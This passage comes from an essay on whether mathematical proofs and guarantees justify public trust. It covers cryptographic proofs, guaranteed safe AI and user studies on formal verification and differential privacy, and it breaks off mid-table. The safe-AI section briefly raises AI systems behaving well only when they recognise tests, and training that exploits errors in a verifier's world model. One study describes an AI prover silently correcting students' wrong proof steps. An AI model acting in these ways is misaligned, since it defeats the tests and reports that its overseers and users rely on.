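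Nine years later Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could change the second coordinate to zero without affecting the six-digit numbers. Both devices would then settle on a key of zero one time in four, and the intruder would know that key. The attack worked against every implementation of Bluetooth, although the system in Lindell's proof would almost certainly have detected it.

The assumptions can fail too. Most security proofs assume that some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, is too hard for anyone to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the theorem has the form "if this problem is hard, then this system is secure". According to Koblitz and Menezes, in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, an unconditional proof that a public-key system (one that lets strangers communicate securely without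 first sharing a secret) is secure would also prove that P ≠ NP. This is the still unproven conjecture that, roughly, some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, write that such proofs are "only as good as the assumptions they are based on", though they add that without proofs cryptographers could offer no guarantees at all.

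On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They also said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have withheld their methods and named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which mathematical problems, such as factoring, are involved or which published proofs are affected.

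If a security proof assumes that a problem is hard and the problem turns out to be easy, the proof is still valid and its theorem still true, but the theorem no longer gives anyone a reason to think the system secure. It was already worthless as a guarantee before the discovery, because the system was weak all along. Even the most careful reader could not have found this out by checking the proof's logic.

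People had a track record instead. Cryptographers believe that a problem is hard because many able people have tried and failed to solve it. Green warned in July 2026, months before the announcement, that too few people had studied even the older problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. He was discussing an attack that Claude had found on HAWK, a proposed method of signing messages that was not yet in use. The attack roughly halved the scheme's bits of security. Halving 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work of breaking a system from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, or some 18 billion billion times fewer.

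*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should rest on how well systems withstand scrutiny. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in people remaining confident, but the argument is sound. It also means that trusting a security proof partly means trusting the people who have tried to break the system.

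Koblitz and Menezes prefer to call these proofs "arguments". They think that non-specialists take "proof" to mean complete certainty and feel that only a small elite could question it, while any educated person may try to follow and doubt an argument. They give no experimental evidence that people react this way.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Safety arguments that end in a probability have the same weakness. The probability is right only if the argument for it is sound, and the chance that it isn't may be much larger than the probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), where they discussed physicists' assurances that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. The full risk has two parts:

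P(failure) = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer argues that its system has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. Experts think there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(failure) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. The risk is eleven times the stated figure, and about ten of the eleven parts come from the possibility of a flaw.

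Suppose a rival developer states a risk of one in a billion, and its argument is just as likely to be flawed. By the same calculation, its system has a risk of about 10 in a million. The rival's stated risk is a thousand times lower than the first developer's, but its system is only about 10% safer. A developer who wants to make a very small probability more credible should therefore focus on having others check the argument. If the first developer reduced the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, its total risk would fall from 11 in a million to 2 in a million.

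The threshold that Buhl and colleagues sketched for chatbots, a one in ten million chance of disaster per year, is very demanding because the safety argument itself may be flawed. If the annual risk is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the developer has to be at least 99.99% sure that the argument is sound, even if a sound argument would reduce the risk to zero.

The formula also applies to proofs. A proof brings the first term close to zero for the failures it covers, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from a wrong specification, a wrong model or a false assumption.

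Both numbers in the second term are hard to estimate. Engineers have methods for rating their confidence in a safety case, but nobody has a record of how often AI safety arguments turn out to be flawed. A flaw in the argument also doesn't mean that the system is dangerous, as VIPER's chips illustrate. Someone who learns that an argument is worthless should return to the risk she would have estimated without it. She could estimate the risk of a new model of bus from the accident record of older buses, but an AI model more capable than any before it may have no comparable record, and experts could reasonably disagree about the second term by a factor of a hundred or more.

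### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think developers of advanced AI should give quantitative guarantees anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose an approach with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof, or it may put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

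For the town's driverless bus, the world model would describe how pedestrians move and how quickly the bus stops on a wet road. The specification might allow at most one collision with a pedestrian in a hundred million kilometres, and the verifier would prove that the bus's control software stays within that limit. This proof would address the worried resident's concern far better than a proof about doors.

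The main argument for formal proofs of safety is that tests cover only the situations somebody tried. This limit matters more as AI becomes more capable, because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. A proof about everything the system could do would not depend on its behaviour in tests.

Developers could also use proofs from an AI that they do not trust. As Cohn noted, checking a proof is generally much easier than constructing one, so a simple, well-understood program can check a proof no matter who or what produced it. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis greatly weakens an objection that a sceptic could still make in 2024, that nobody had the labour to write proofs about systems of this size.

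Better provers do not ensure that the world model is accurate, however. Cohn could not prove that a description of a simple chip matched the chip. A world model for the bus has to describe children, cyclists and ice, and one for a chatbot has to describe what millions of people might do with its answers. If the bus's model leaves out children who run after footballs, a proof that the bus is safe can be valid even though the bus would hit them.

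Attackers make this harder still. Koblitz and Menezes report that cryptographers' formal definitions of an attacker have repeatedly left out things that real attackers do. For example, some attackers learned secrets by timing a device's calculations, which designers had not thought to include in their models. A similar problem could arise without an attacker if developers train an AI system until it passes the verifier, because the training might favour behaviour that passes by exploiting errors in the world model.

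Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It could include a wide range of possible pedestrians, including very reckless ones, and a guarantee that covers all of them would still hold despite many errors about any one pedestrian. Engineers could also write a cautious specification that mainly concerns the bus itself, such as that it never drive too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. This requirement is much easier to define than "safe for pedestrians", and meeting it would prevent many of the same accidents.

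Such caution makes a system less useful. For example, a bus that stops for every blowing leaf will run late. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of what people want from AI they can get from systems with narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings. A driverless bus on a fixed route is fairly close to being such a system, but AI companies are now trying to write safety cases for general-purpose chatbots, which answer any question from anyone and are about as far from that description as a system can be.

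## Do mathematical proofs change lay trust?

A developer who announces a proof usually hopes it will make people trust the system more. Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification*, pointed out that no study had yet looked at how formal verification affects the people who use verified software. Two teams have since studied this. One asked people what would attract them to a password manager, and most liked the idea of a mathematical guarantee. The other gave randomly chosen people a robo-advisor with or without a proof, and people trusted the two versions about equally.

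### An inheritance to invest

Tausch and colleagues ran the robo-advisor experiment online with 520 people in Germany in the weeks around New Year 2025. Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and asking an online bank for help investing some of it. For 128 participants, the bank's adviser was a man named Holger Müller. For the rest, it was a program called FinBot, and they were randomly assigned to read different information about it. One group of 129 read nothing about any checks, 130 read that the TÜV, a German organisation best known for inspecting cars, had tested and certified FinBot, and 133 read that a computer-checked proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

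The certified group also read that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and the verified group read that the proof did not ensure that FinBot followed proper standards and processes.

The adviser then asked about the participant's finances and preferences and proposed a mixture of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. Participants chose how much of the €100,000 to hand over, knowing that the rest would stay in an account and lose value to inflation and fees. They then filled in questionnaires. Tausch and colleagues had predicted that trust and investment would be higher for the certified FinBot than for the unchecked one, and highest for the verified one.

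| | Unchecked FinBot | Certified FinBot | Verified FinBot | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

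Trust in FinBot was very slightly lower with the proof, but chance easily explains the differences. The study may have been too small to detect a real effect, but the published means and standard deviations imply that the proof's true effect on trust probably lies between a fall of about 0.34 points and a rise of about 0.10 (a 95% confidence interval). The proof may therefore have raised trust a little, but hardly by enough to matter to a bank. People who reported more trust also invested more, and trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount invested, so the trust questionnaire was not just measuring noise.

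The results for investment are much less clear. The paper's subtitle is "Irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior?", and the second half of that question rests on the median of €65,000 for the verified FinBot. Tausch and colleagues found no significant difference in investment between the three versions of FinBot with either of their two statistical tests. Medians can also mislead when people favour round numbers, as these participants did. If five people invest €20,000, €50,000, €50,000, €80,000 and €80,000, and one of them moves from €50,000 to €80,000, the median rises by €30,000 but the mean by only €6,000.

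In the experiment, the mean investment was about €4,300 higher with the verified FinBot than with the unchecked one. Individual investments varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about €3,000 less to about €12,000 more. The proof may well have increased investment, but this evidence is too weak to call it decisive.

The proof's only clear effect was on how well people felt they understood FinBot. Tausch and colleagues welcome this as a sign that verification helps people form an idea of what a system does. But the questionnaire measured agreement with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works", which shows how confident people were in their idea, not whether it was right. The description stated that somebody had proved FinBot correct but included very little about how it picks investments, so some participants may have felt better informed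 than they were.

### Why the proof may have had so little effect

Participants may have overlooked the proof. The experiment's only check question was about who had put together and managed the portfolio, so nobody had to show that they had noticed the proof or knew what it meant. Tausch and colleagues suspect that many did not understand it, since formal verification is unfamiliar and the materials explained it only briefly. The caveat about standards and processes, which the unchecked group did not read, might also have offset some of the reassurance.

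The money was also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by trusting FinBot. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge this and are preparing a follow-up with financial incentives and a longer explanation of what verification means.

Participants may instead have understood the proof well enough but still had no reason to trust FinBot much more. An investor's main worry is that the market will fall, and a robo-advisor that perfectly respects her wishes can still lose her money. She may also assume that a bank would not offer customers a program that ignores their answers, in which case the proof only confirms what she already believed. The questionnaire asked how much people trusted FinBot in general, so it might have missed a rise in trust on the one point that the proof covered.

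A better explanation of the proof might raise trust if people did not understand it, but if they already assumed that the system worked correctly, it would only give them a firmer reason for the trust they had. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. In an earlier study led by Magdalena Wischnewski, who also worked on this one, a seal indicating a mathematical proof did not raise trust either, so the result is probably not specific to FinBot.

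### News of a gain or a loss

In the last part of the experiment, participants imagined that five years had passed. Half learned that their adviser had earned 10% a year, and half that it had lost 3% a year. At those rates, €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €43,000.

News of a gain or loss affected trust far more than any certificate or proof did. Trust was about one point higher on the five-point scale after a gain than after a loss, and participants rated dependability 4.91 out of seven after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. These differences also show that people's answers could change substantially in an imaginary scenario, which weakens the objection that participants did not take it seriously.

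Tausch and colleagues regard this reaction as a problem. Investment results depend on many things besides an adviser's quality, and participants read that the market had moved for or against them. The criticism is only partly fair, because the text also attributed the result to a successful or unsuccessful investment strategy, and someone who reads that her adviser's strategy failed has good reason to think less of the adviser. But a proof that covers every possible client is much better evidence that FinBot will respect a client's preferences than one portfolio's returns are, and participants gave the proof no visible weight.

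The researchers had also expected that people who had read about a certificate or a proof would feel let down by a loss and lose more trust than the others. The fall in trust after a loss differed somewhat between the four advisers (p = 0.038), but no single pair of advisers differed significantly, and the ratings of mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern. Tausch and colleagues suggest that trust in the human adviser, which had started highest, may have fallen most. There is no clear sign that the proof made the fall in trust in FinBot either smaller or larger.

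### "Mathematically correct" password managers

A password manager is a program that stores passwords in an encrypted vault and can generate new ones. Carreira and colleagues asked 200 people, with an average age of 26, to read a short news story about password managers and then say how strongly they agreed that each of seven features would make them more willing to use one.

The survey described the program as "mathematically correct" and explained that "its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof". It never used the term "formal verification", which hardly anyone knows. Another item on the list was certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", which Carreira and colleagues had invented to find out whether people would agree to anything that sounded good.

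| Feature | Would be more willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the (invented) Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| Comes with tutorials or other support | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

Of the 200 participants, 173 (86.5%) responded favorably to mathematical correctness and 153 to the invented certifier. Most of the approval of mathematics may therefore just reflect a general readiness to approve of good-sounding features, which makes the 86.5% look like much weaker support for premise 2 than it would on its own. When Carreira and colleagues compared the features in pairs, most of the differences were not significant.

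They nevertheless conclude that users seem more willing to use a verified password manager than an unverified one. By the same reasoning, users are more willing to use one approved by a body nobody has heard of. This may be true, and people can reasonably assume that a certifier named in a survey is real and competent. But a public that trusts an unknown certifier would reward a careless developer who invented one.

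When explaining their answers, 67 participants mentioned mathematics itself, including one who valued it "because mathematics doesn't lie". More than half of all participants mentioned security, and one of them expected a mathematically correct program to generate the strongest passwords. None of the participants had seen a specification, so they could not know whether the proof concerned password strength, vault encryption or something else. People who were indifferent or opposed to the idea tended to distrust password managers in general or say they did not understand.

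Users care much more about some of the properties a proof could cover than others. Carreira and colleagues asked people which of several failures would make them stop using a password manager. If it exposed the contents of the vault, 96% said they would stop, compared with 54.5% if they asked for a password with at least two digits and got one with none. A proof that the generator follows such requests would be relatively easy to state, but it would rule out the failure that bothers people least.

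### Three people out of ten

Before the survey, Carreira and colleagues had tried out a prototype on 15 people from their own circle of contacts. Ten of them used a version of an existing password manager, Bitwarden, in which a green icon marked the features that were supposed to be formally verified, with a short explanation. The other five used the ordinary version. (None of the features really had a proof behind them, and the researchers told participants only that some verified features were not fully implemented.)

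Six of the ten participants correctly named the password generator and the storage as verified. Three thought the whole product was verified, and one could not say. One participant explained the mistake, "I saw the icon in several places." When the researchers asked what the icon meant, five people mentioned formal verification and the other five gave answers about security, for example that the passwords were safe.

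With a sample of ten people, the true share who overestimate what a proof covers could be quite small or well over half. But the mistake is a natural one, because several icons scattered across a screen seem to apply to the whole screen. The bus passenger would make the same mistake if she heard about the proof for the doors and then stepped out in front of the bus. The researchers also took some care to explain the icons, which an advertiser might not do.

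### Liking a feature and being moved by it

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Carreira and colleagues in effect asked people whether proofs matter to them, while Tausch and colleagues mentioned a proof to some people and not to others. Similarly, most travellers would agree that good fire doors make them more willing to stay at a hotel, but if a booking site mentioned the doors to a random half of its visitors, bookings might not change at all, because people already assume that a hotel has fire doors and choose by price and location.

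A list of features draws people's attention to each one and encourages them to approve of it, which they can do without giving up a lower price or an easier program. The question also required participants to predict how a feature would influence them, and people can be wrong about that. In the robo-advisor experiment, the researchers instead inferred the proof's influence by comparing people who had read about it with similar people who had not. Those who read about the proof also had the bank, the portfolio and their feelings about investing to consider, which could draw their attention away from it.

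People can also be willing to use a product without trusting it. A person might choose a verified password manager over an unverified one, other things being equal, without thinking she can depend on either. Tausch and colleagues' results for investment, which leave room for a modest effect, are compatible with this.

The wording differed too. Participants in the password survey read that the program was "as trustworthy as" a proof, so the description already called it trustworthy. Participants in the robo-advisor experiment read about a guarantee of correct functioning, followed by a warning about what the guarantee didn't cover. A proof may also be more relevant to a password manager, whose main job is to keep secrets, than to an adviser whose results depend on the market.

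Nobody has separated these explanations. A researcher could test them fairly cheaply by describing a password manager to several hundred people, mentioning the proof to a random half, and asking everyone how much they trust the program and whether they would install it. Of the two existing studies, the randomised one is better evidence about premise 2 because it measured a change in trust instead of asking people to imagine one.

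### Students who could check what Lean had proved

Neither study let people look at what the proof covered and judge it for themselves. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with students at the University of California, Berkeley. The system translates each step of a student's proof from ordinary mathematical English into the proof-checking language Lean, then translates the Lean version back into English so that the student can see how it interpreted her. It puts a green mark beside each step that Lean has verified.

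Guo and colleagues watched 23 students from an advanced linear algebra course use the system for about an hour and a half each. Before submitting a proof, students rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. When the system marked a proof they doubted as correct, their confidence did not jump. One student who had given her proof a 2 said, "Oh, it says it's correct, that's surprising." She became more confident only after she compared each step with the system's interpretation and read a note that filled in the step she had doubted. Other students described the same gradual process, though Guo and colleagues base this finding on such comments, not on average ratings.

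The students were right to check, because the system misrepresented 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 wrong ones. It did worse on wrong steps because Lean often could not process a step with a small slip, such as mismatched matrix sizes. The AI model that wrote the Lean version kept revising it until Lean could process it, and sometimes corrected the student's mistake in doing so. Lean then verified the corrected step, and a green mark appeared beside the student's wrong one.

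Students usually noticed when the system misrepresented a step, agreeing with experts on 83% of such steps. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake by noticing that the system had corrected it without flagging the change. But they paid the most attention to steps with error messages and tended to leave the green steps until the end. Three times, a student missed a mistranslation and then wasted effort in the wrong place.

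Towards the end of the session, Guo and colleagues invited the students to open the Lean code. Twenty of the 23 said it was useful to know that the code was there, although reading it gave them nothing they needed. One said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind." This trust would be just as strong if the code were bad. The other three learned something from the explanatory comments in the code. One found that a step had passed for a trivial reason, because both sides of an equation were zero, and another found that the prover had assumed the conclusion in order to prove it.

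These students were not lay people in the relevant sense, because most studied computer science and they were checking translations of their own work, so they knew exactly what each step was supposed to mean. The study also had no comparison group whose green marks came from an ordinary chatbot. It does suggest that people can respond sensibly to a proof when they can compare what it covers with what they wanted it to cover. When the students could not read the proof, most were reassured by its existence.

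### A meaningless equation

People who are impressed by mathematics as such may give credit to mathematics that supports nothing. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested this with 200 Americans who had a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. Each read the summaries of two real papers, one about how a fishing and foraging people share food and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the summaries, chosen at random. The sentence announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It had no meaning in either summary.

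Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the summary with the equation 4.7 points more than the one without. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences and 13.9 points among people from other fields such as education. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, the equation made no significant difference (−1.3 points). The advantage was no smaller among participants who had read over 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100.

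The average difference of 4.7 points is small compared with the variation between participants, whose ratings of the two summaries often differed by 20 points or more in either direction. Participants were also judging research, with no system to rely on and nothing at stake. All of them had postgraduate degrees, and less educated people might be more impressed by the equation or might skip it.

Nobody appears to have repeated Eriksson's experiment directly, and similar studies have had mixed results. Tal and Wansink (2014) reported in *Blinded with science* that trivial graphs and formulas in advertisements increased people's belief in the product, but Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) could not reproduce their findings.

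A related effect has held up better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes studies in which people rated explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant facts about the brain. In the online study, people with less expertise rated bad explanations more highly when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience, while experts rated them lower. Participants also rated proper explanations above bad ones, which merely repeated the finding. So people can be swayed by irrelevant science and still notice a difference in quality, probably in part because they need no training to recognise a repetition. A gap between a specification and what a customer needs is much less obvious, especially if the customer never sees the specification.

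### No good proof against a bad one

On premise 2, the only randomised experiment on a verified product that measured trust directly in this way found no increase, and its results rule out a large increase for that product and that description. The experiment does not settle whether a proof changes what people do with their money. The password survey shows that people like the idea of a mathematical guarantee. That is a reason to run better experiments, but it is hardly evidence that the guarantee would change their trust.

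The evidence on premise 3 is even thinner, because neither Tausch and colleagues nor Carreira and colleagues varied the quality of the proof. The quality of the translations in LeanSide did vary, but by accident, and the people judging them had mathematical training. Eriksson varied only whether a worthless equation was present. His results suggest that some educated readers reward bad mathematics, but he did not test good mathematics, which the same readers might have rewarded more.

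The null result for FinBot does not settle premise 3 either. Even if a strong proof doesn't change trust, people could plausibly trust a weakly supported system less because the weak proof puts them off. For example, a customer who had assumed that her bank's program was sound might be alarmed to learn that the only thing anyone had proved about it was that it adds up her balance correctly.

An experiment could test whether lay trust depends on what a proof guarantees. One group would read that a program is proven to choose low-risk investments for every cautious client, and another that a program is proven to display a correct total. Participants without training in logic could not check either proof, but they could tell which guarantee they would prefer. If the two groups trusted their programs equally, the most likely explanation would be that participants had responded to the word "proof"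 without considering what was proved.

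## Does trust follow the strength of a guarantee? Evidence from differential privacy

Privacy researchers have come much closer to testing premise 3 than anyone who has studied proofs of correctness. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from statistics about a group. A single number, epsilon (ε), sets its strength, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Few members of the public could check the proof behind the guarantee, but a researcher can vary epsilon alone and see whether people become more reluctant to share their data.

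### What epsilon guarantees

Suppose a company asks its staff whether they want their manager replaced, and publishes the number who say yes. If the manager knows every answer but one, the exact total reveals how the remaining employee answered. The company can protect that employee by adding a random number, called noise, to the total before publishing it.

A procedure M is differentially private, for a given ε, if

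Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible results. In words, adding or removing one person's data can make no result more than e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. If epsilon were zero, the factor would be 1 and nobody's data would make any difference, so the statistics would be useless.

For a count, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The distribution peaks at zero, and a noise value of x is e^(−ε|x|) times as likely as no noise. One employee, Nina, can change the true total by at most one, so she changes the likelihood of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

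Suppose ten of Nina's colleagues said yes. The true total is 11 if she also said yes and 10 if she stayed out. The manager's best strategy is to guess that she said yes whenever the published figure is above the midpoint, 10.5. If she stayed out, he makes that guess only when the noise exceeds 0.5, which has a probability of ½e^(−ε/2). If she said yes, the probability that he makes that guess is 1 − ½e^(−ε/2).

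| Epsilon | He guesses "yes" if she stayed out | He guesses "yes" if she said yes | Limit set by the definition (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 reports | 52 in 100 reports | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 7.4 times |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 55 times |

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) gives the same odds for a nearly identical example in which the risky answer is "no". At an epsilon of 2, Nina's answer makes the manager's guess about 4.4 times as likely, well below the limit of 7.4. The limit is higher because it must also hold for the most revealing figures, and any figure above 11 is 7.4 times as likely if she said yes. According to *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023), epsilon is hard to interpret, even for the people who have to choose it, because it describes the worst case.

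### Descriptions that leave out the strength

Companies often tell the public that they use differential privacy without explaining how strong their version is. Apple at first did not publish its epsilon. When outside researchers worked it out from the software, they found the protection much weaker than academics usually consider reasonable. Critics call such practices privacy theater, meaning measures that make people feel better protected while doing little or nothing to protect them.

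The strength of the guarantee also depends on where noise is added. In the central model, an organisation collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the local model, each person's phone or computer adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never has the true data. Both models are differentially private, but a hacker who breaks into the organisation's database can read people's real medical histories under the central model and only altered versions under the local one.

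Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the press and academic papers, and reduced them to six typical ones. None of the six indicated whether the system was central or local. The researchers then asked 1,208 Americans to imagine being asked for their salary or medical records. Each person read one of the six descriptions, or nothing about privacy protection, and judged whether various people could access the data.

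The descriptions raised people's expectations haphazardly. One consisted of little more than the claim that differential privacy is "the gold standard in data privacy and protection". It nearly doubled the odds that people thought hackers could not learn their information (the number of people who thought so for each person who didn't). That belief is true of a local system but false of a typical central one. Another description, which included a promise of "almost no risk", multiplied the odds by about 2.6. No description significantly changed people's expectations about whether the organisation itself would see their data.

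None of the six descriptions significantly changed how many people were willing to share. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of sharing to odds about 1.5 times as high. With only about 170 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

This seems surprising given the other survey that Cummings and colleagues ran, in which 1,216 people said which kinds of leak they wanted to know more about. For each kind they picked, the researchers told them, at random, that there was no risk, that the risk equalled the chance of someone breaking into their bank account in the next year, or that it was higher. Among people concerned about hackers, the odds of sharing their data were about three times as high with no risk as with the highest risk. That would be the difference, for example, between 75 and 50 people in 100 sharing. People also responded to the risk of their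 data reaching the police, another organisation, or the people who had asked for it.

They did not respond detectably to the risk that published graphs would reveal their data, the only one of these leaks that a typical central system prevents. The researchers explain the apparent contradiction by arguing that a description can persuade someone to share only if it reassures her about a leak she cares about. No single leak concerned much more than 60% of people, and each description reassured people about only some of the leaks, so the average effect would be small.

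### A request for browsing histories

Not disclosing epsilon would be most harmful if it led people to share data that was barely protected. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) tested whether this happens in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, using a request that seemed real. They asked 308 Americans to share which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. A program on each person's own computer would first randomly change some of the answers from yes to no or no to yes.

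With the strongest protection, each of the 200 answers had a 49% chance of changing, so about 98 would be wrong and the researchers could learn almost nothing about an individual. With the weakest, the chance was 1%, so about two answers would change. The epsilon for the whole list was 9 with the strongest protection, 220 with a middle version, and 920 with the weakest.

Participants read one of three explanations. One, from Uber, praised differential privacy without mentioning epsilon. Another, adapted from Apple, gave the value of epsilon but not its meaning. The third, written by the researchers, stated how many of a participant's answers would change. Those who agreed to share then watched a progress bar that appeared to show their history uploading, although nothing left their computers.

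Smart and colleagues expected the vague explanations to attract more people than the clear one when the protection was weak, and fewer when it was strong. They found that neither the explanation nor epsilon had a significant effect. About 76% of participants gave the same answer as they had before reading anything about privacy protection. Many said they had nothing to hide or wanted to help the researchers, while others refused because the information was too sensitive or they distrusted the people asking.

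About 64% of participants had been willing to share before they heard of any protection, and someone who would share with no protection has no reason to refuse when it is weak. This result therefore doesn't show that people are gullible. Strong protection should have changed the decisions of only the other 36%, or about 12 people in each of the nine groups. In the group with weak protection and a clear explanation, none of the nine people who had at first refused changed their minds. The researchers had hoped to see this pattern, but a larger replication did not support their hypotheses.

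Many participants also misunderstood the protection. In this experiment and an earlier one with 365 people, 59% realised that a thief who stole the data could not be certain which sites a person had visited. Only 29% in the earlier experiment and 39% in this one realised that the same was true of the researchers.

### When people learn the odds

Nanayakkara and colleagues gave people the information most real descriptions omit. They asked 963 Americans to imagine they were unhappy with their manager, that a staff survey asked whether they felt supported, and that the manager might retaliate if he believed they had answered "no". Most participants read about a privacy method with an epsilon of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4. Some of them read the odds from the table above, with or without a picture of 100 little reports. Others saw five sample reports the manager might receive if they answered honestly,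 and five he might receive if they didn't.

As epsilon rose, fewer people were willing to answer honestly or take part. Each increase of one in epsilon multiplied the odds of sharing by about 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.89). If 70 people in 100 would share at an epsilon of 0.1, this implies that about 51 would at an epsilon of 4. Each participant saw only one epsilon, so they could not have been comparing a strong guarantee with a weak one. This is good evidence for a version of premise 3, but it is about what people say they would do, and the researchers did not ask how much participants trusted the method.

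Some other participants read a standard description of differential privacy that didn't mention epsilon, and some read about no protection. People who learned the odds in writing were more likely to share than those who read the standard description (odds ratio about 2.5). The published estimates imply that the standard description made people no more willing to share than no protection did, and possibly slightly less. That fits the finding that typical descriptions do not make people more willing to share.

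People who saw the sample reports did worse on questions about the risk than people who were told the odds, and worse even than people who had no protection to understand. Yet they were the most willing to share their data, with odds almost four times as high as those of people who read the standard description. The reports were genuine random draws, but some showed impossible totals, such as fractions or negative numbers, which may have made the noise look more protective than it was. A company that wanted as much data as possible would do best to choose the explanation that people understood least, and it could do so without lying.

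People who learned the odds were not significantly more confident that they understood the protection than those who read the standard description, but they were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide. People's own sense of understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation works.

Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, found an even closer connection between epsilon and refusals. They asked 311 people, mostly in Britain, to imagine giving their chat messages or medical records to a charitable project. Each person made 225 quick decisions, seeing only a risk such as "In 1 out of 100 cases data misuse can occur". The researchers had calculated the risk from epsilon and the number of people in the dataset, and never mentioned differential privacy. The share of refusals rose steadily with epsilon, with a correlation of 0.93 across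 the nine values tested.

Overall, half of the responses were refusals at an epsilon of about 1.1, but this threshold varied widely with the type of data and the size of the dataset. It was 0.17 for chat messages and 2.09 for medical records. It rose from 0.31 for a dataset of 10,000 people to 4.54 for one of 10 million, because an individual is harder to identify in a larger dataset.

Going through 225 risks in a row must have made the differences between them hard to ignore. "Data misuse" was also a loose description, since the formula behind the figures gives an upper limit, under pessimistic assumptions, on an attacker's chance of identifying someone. Weiss and colleagues show that people can respond consistently to a stated risk, which is much easier than judging a guarantee.

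### Who gets to see the data

Only one of the experiments, *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024), included direct questions about trust. It varied the strength of the protection by changing where noise is added, and left out epsilon. The researchers told 698 Americans that a non-profit was collecting medical records for research, and described its system as either local or central. Some participants read short texts. Others saw a privacy label, modelled on food nutrition labels, that showed whether each of five groups, such as hackers, employees and the police, could see a patient's information.

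Participants trusted the non-profit more to protect patients' privacy when the system was local than when it was central. Their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2), and their odds of agreeing to share were about 1.5 times as high. The difference is in the right direction, since a local system prevents every listed leak that a central one does, plus four more.

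People did this even though they understood the local system less well. Out of five questions about who could see the data, they got about one fewer right than people who read about the central system, apparently because they did not expect protection from the organisation they were giving the data to. The privacy labels raised scores by about one question compared with the best text from earlier research. The researchers concede that the labels gave the answers to the questions they asked, but argue that patients need to know this information.

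A label combined with a short account of how the method works also produced more trust than the earlier text, and the researchers recommend pairing the two. The evidence for this is thin, because the combination was the only one of seven new explanations that differed significantly from the earlier text in trust, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers added a metaphor.

For premise 3, it would be more useful to know whether the labels widened the gap in trust between the strong system and the weak one. *Models Matter* reports a single estimate of that gap across all the explanations, so it does not show whether the gap was wider among people who understood the protection better.

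### Why the results differ

| Study | What people learned about the strength | Decision | Did weaker protection reduce sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
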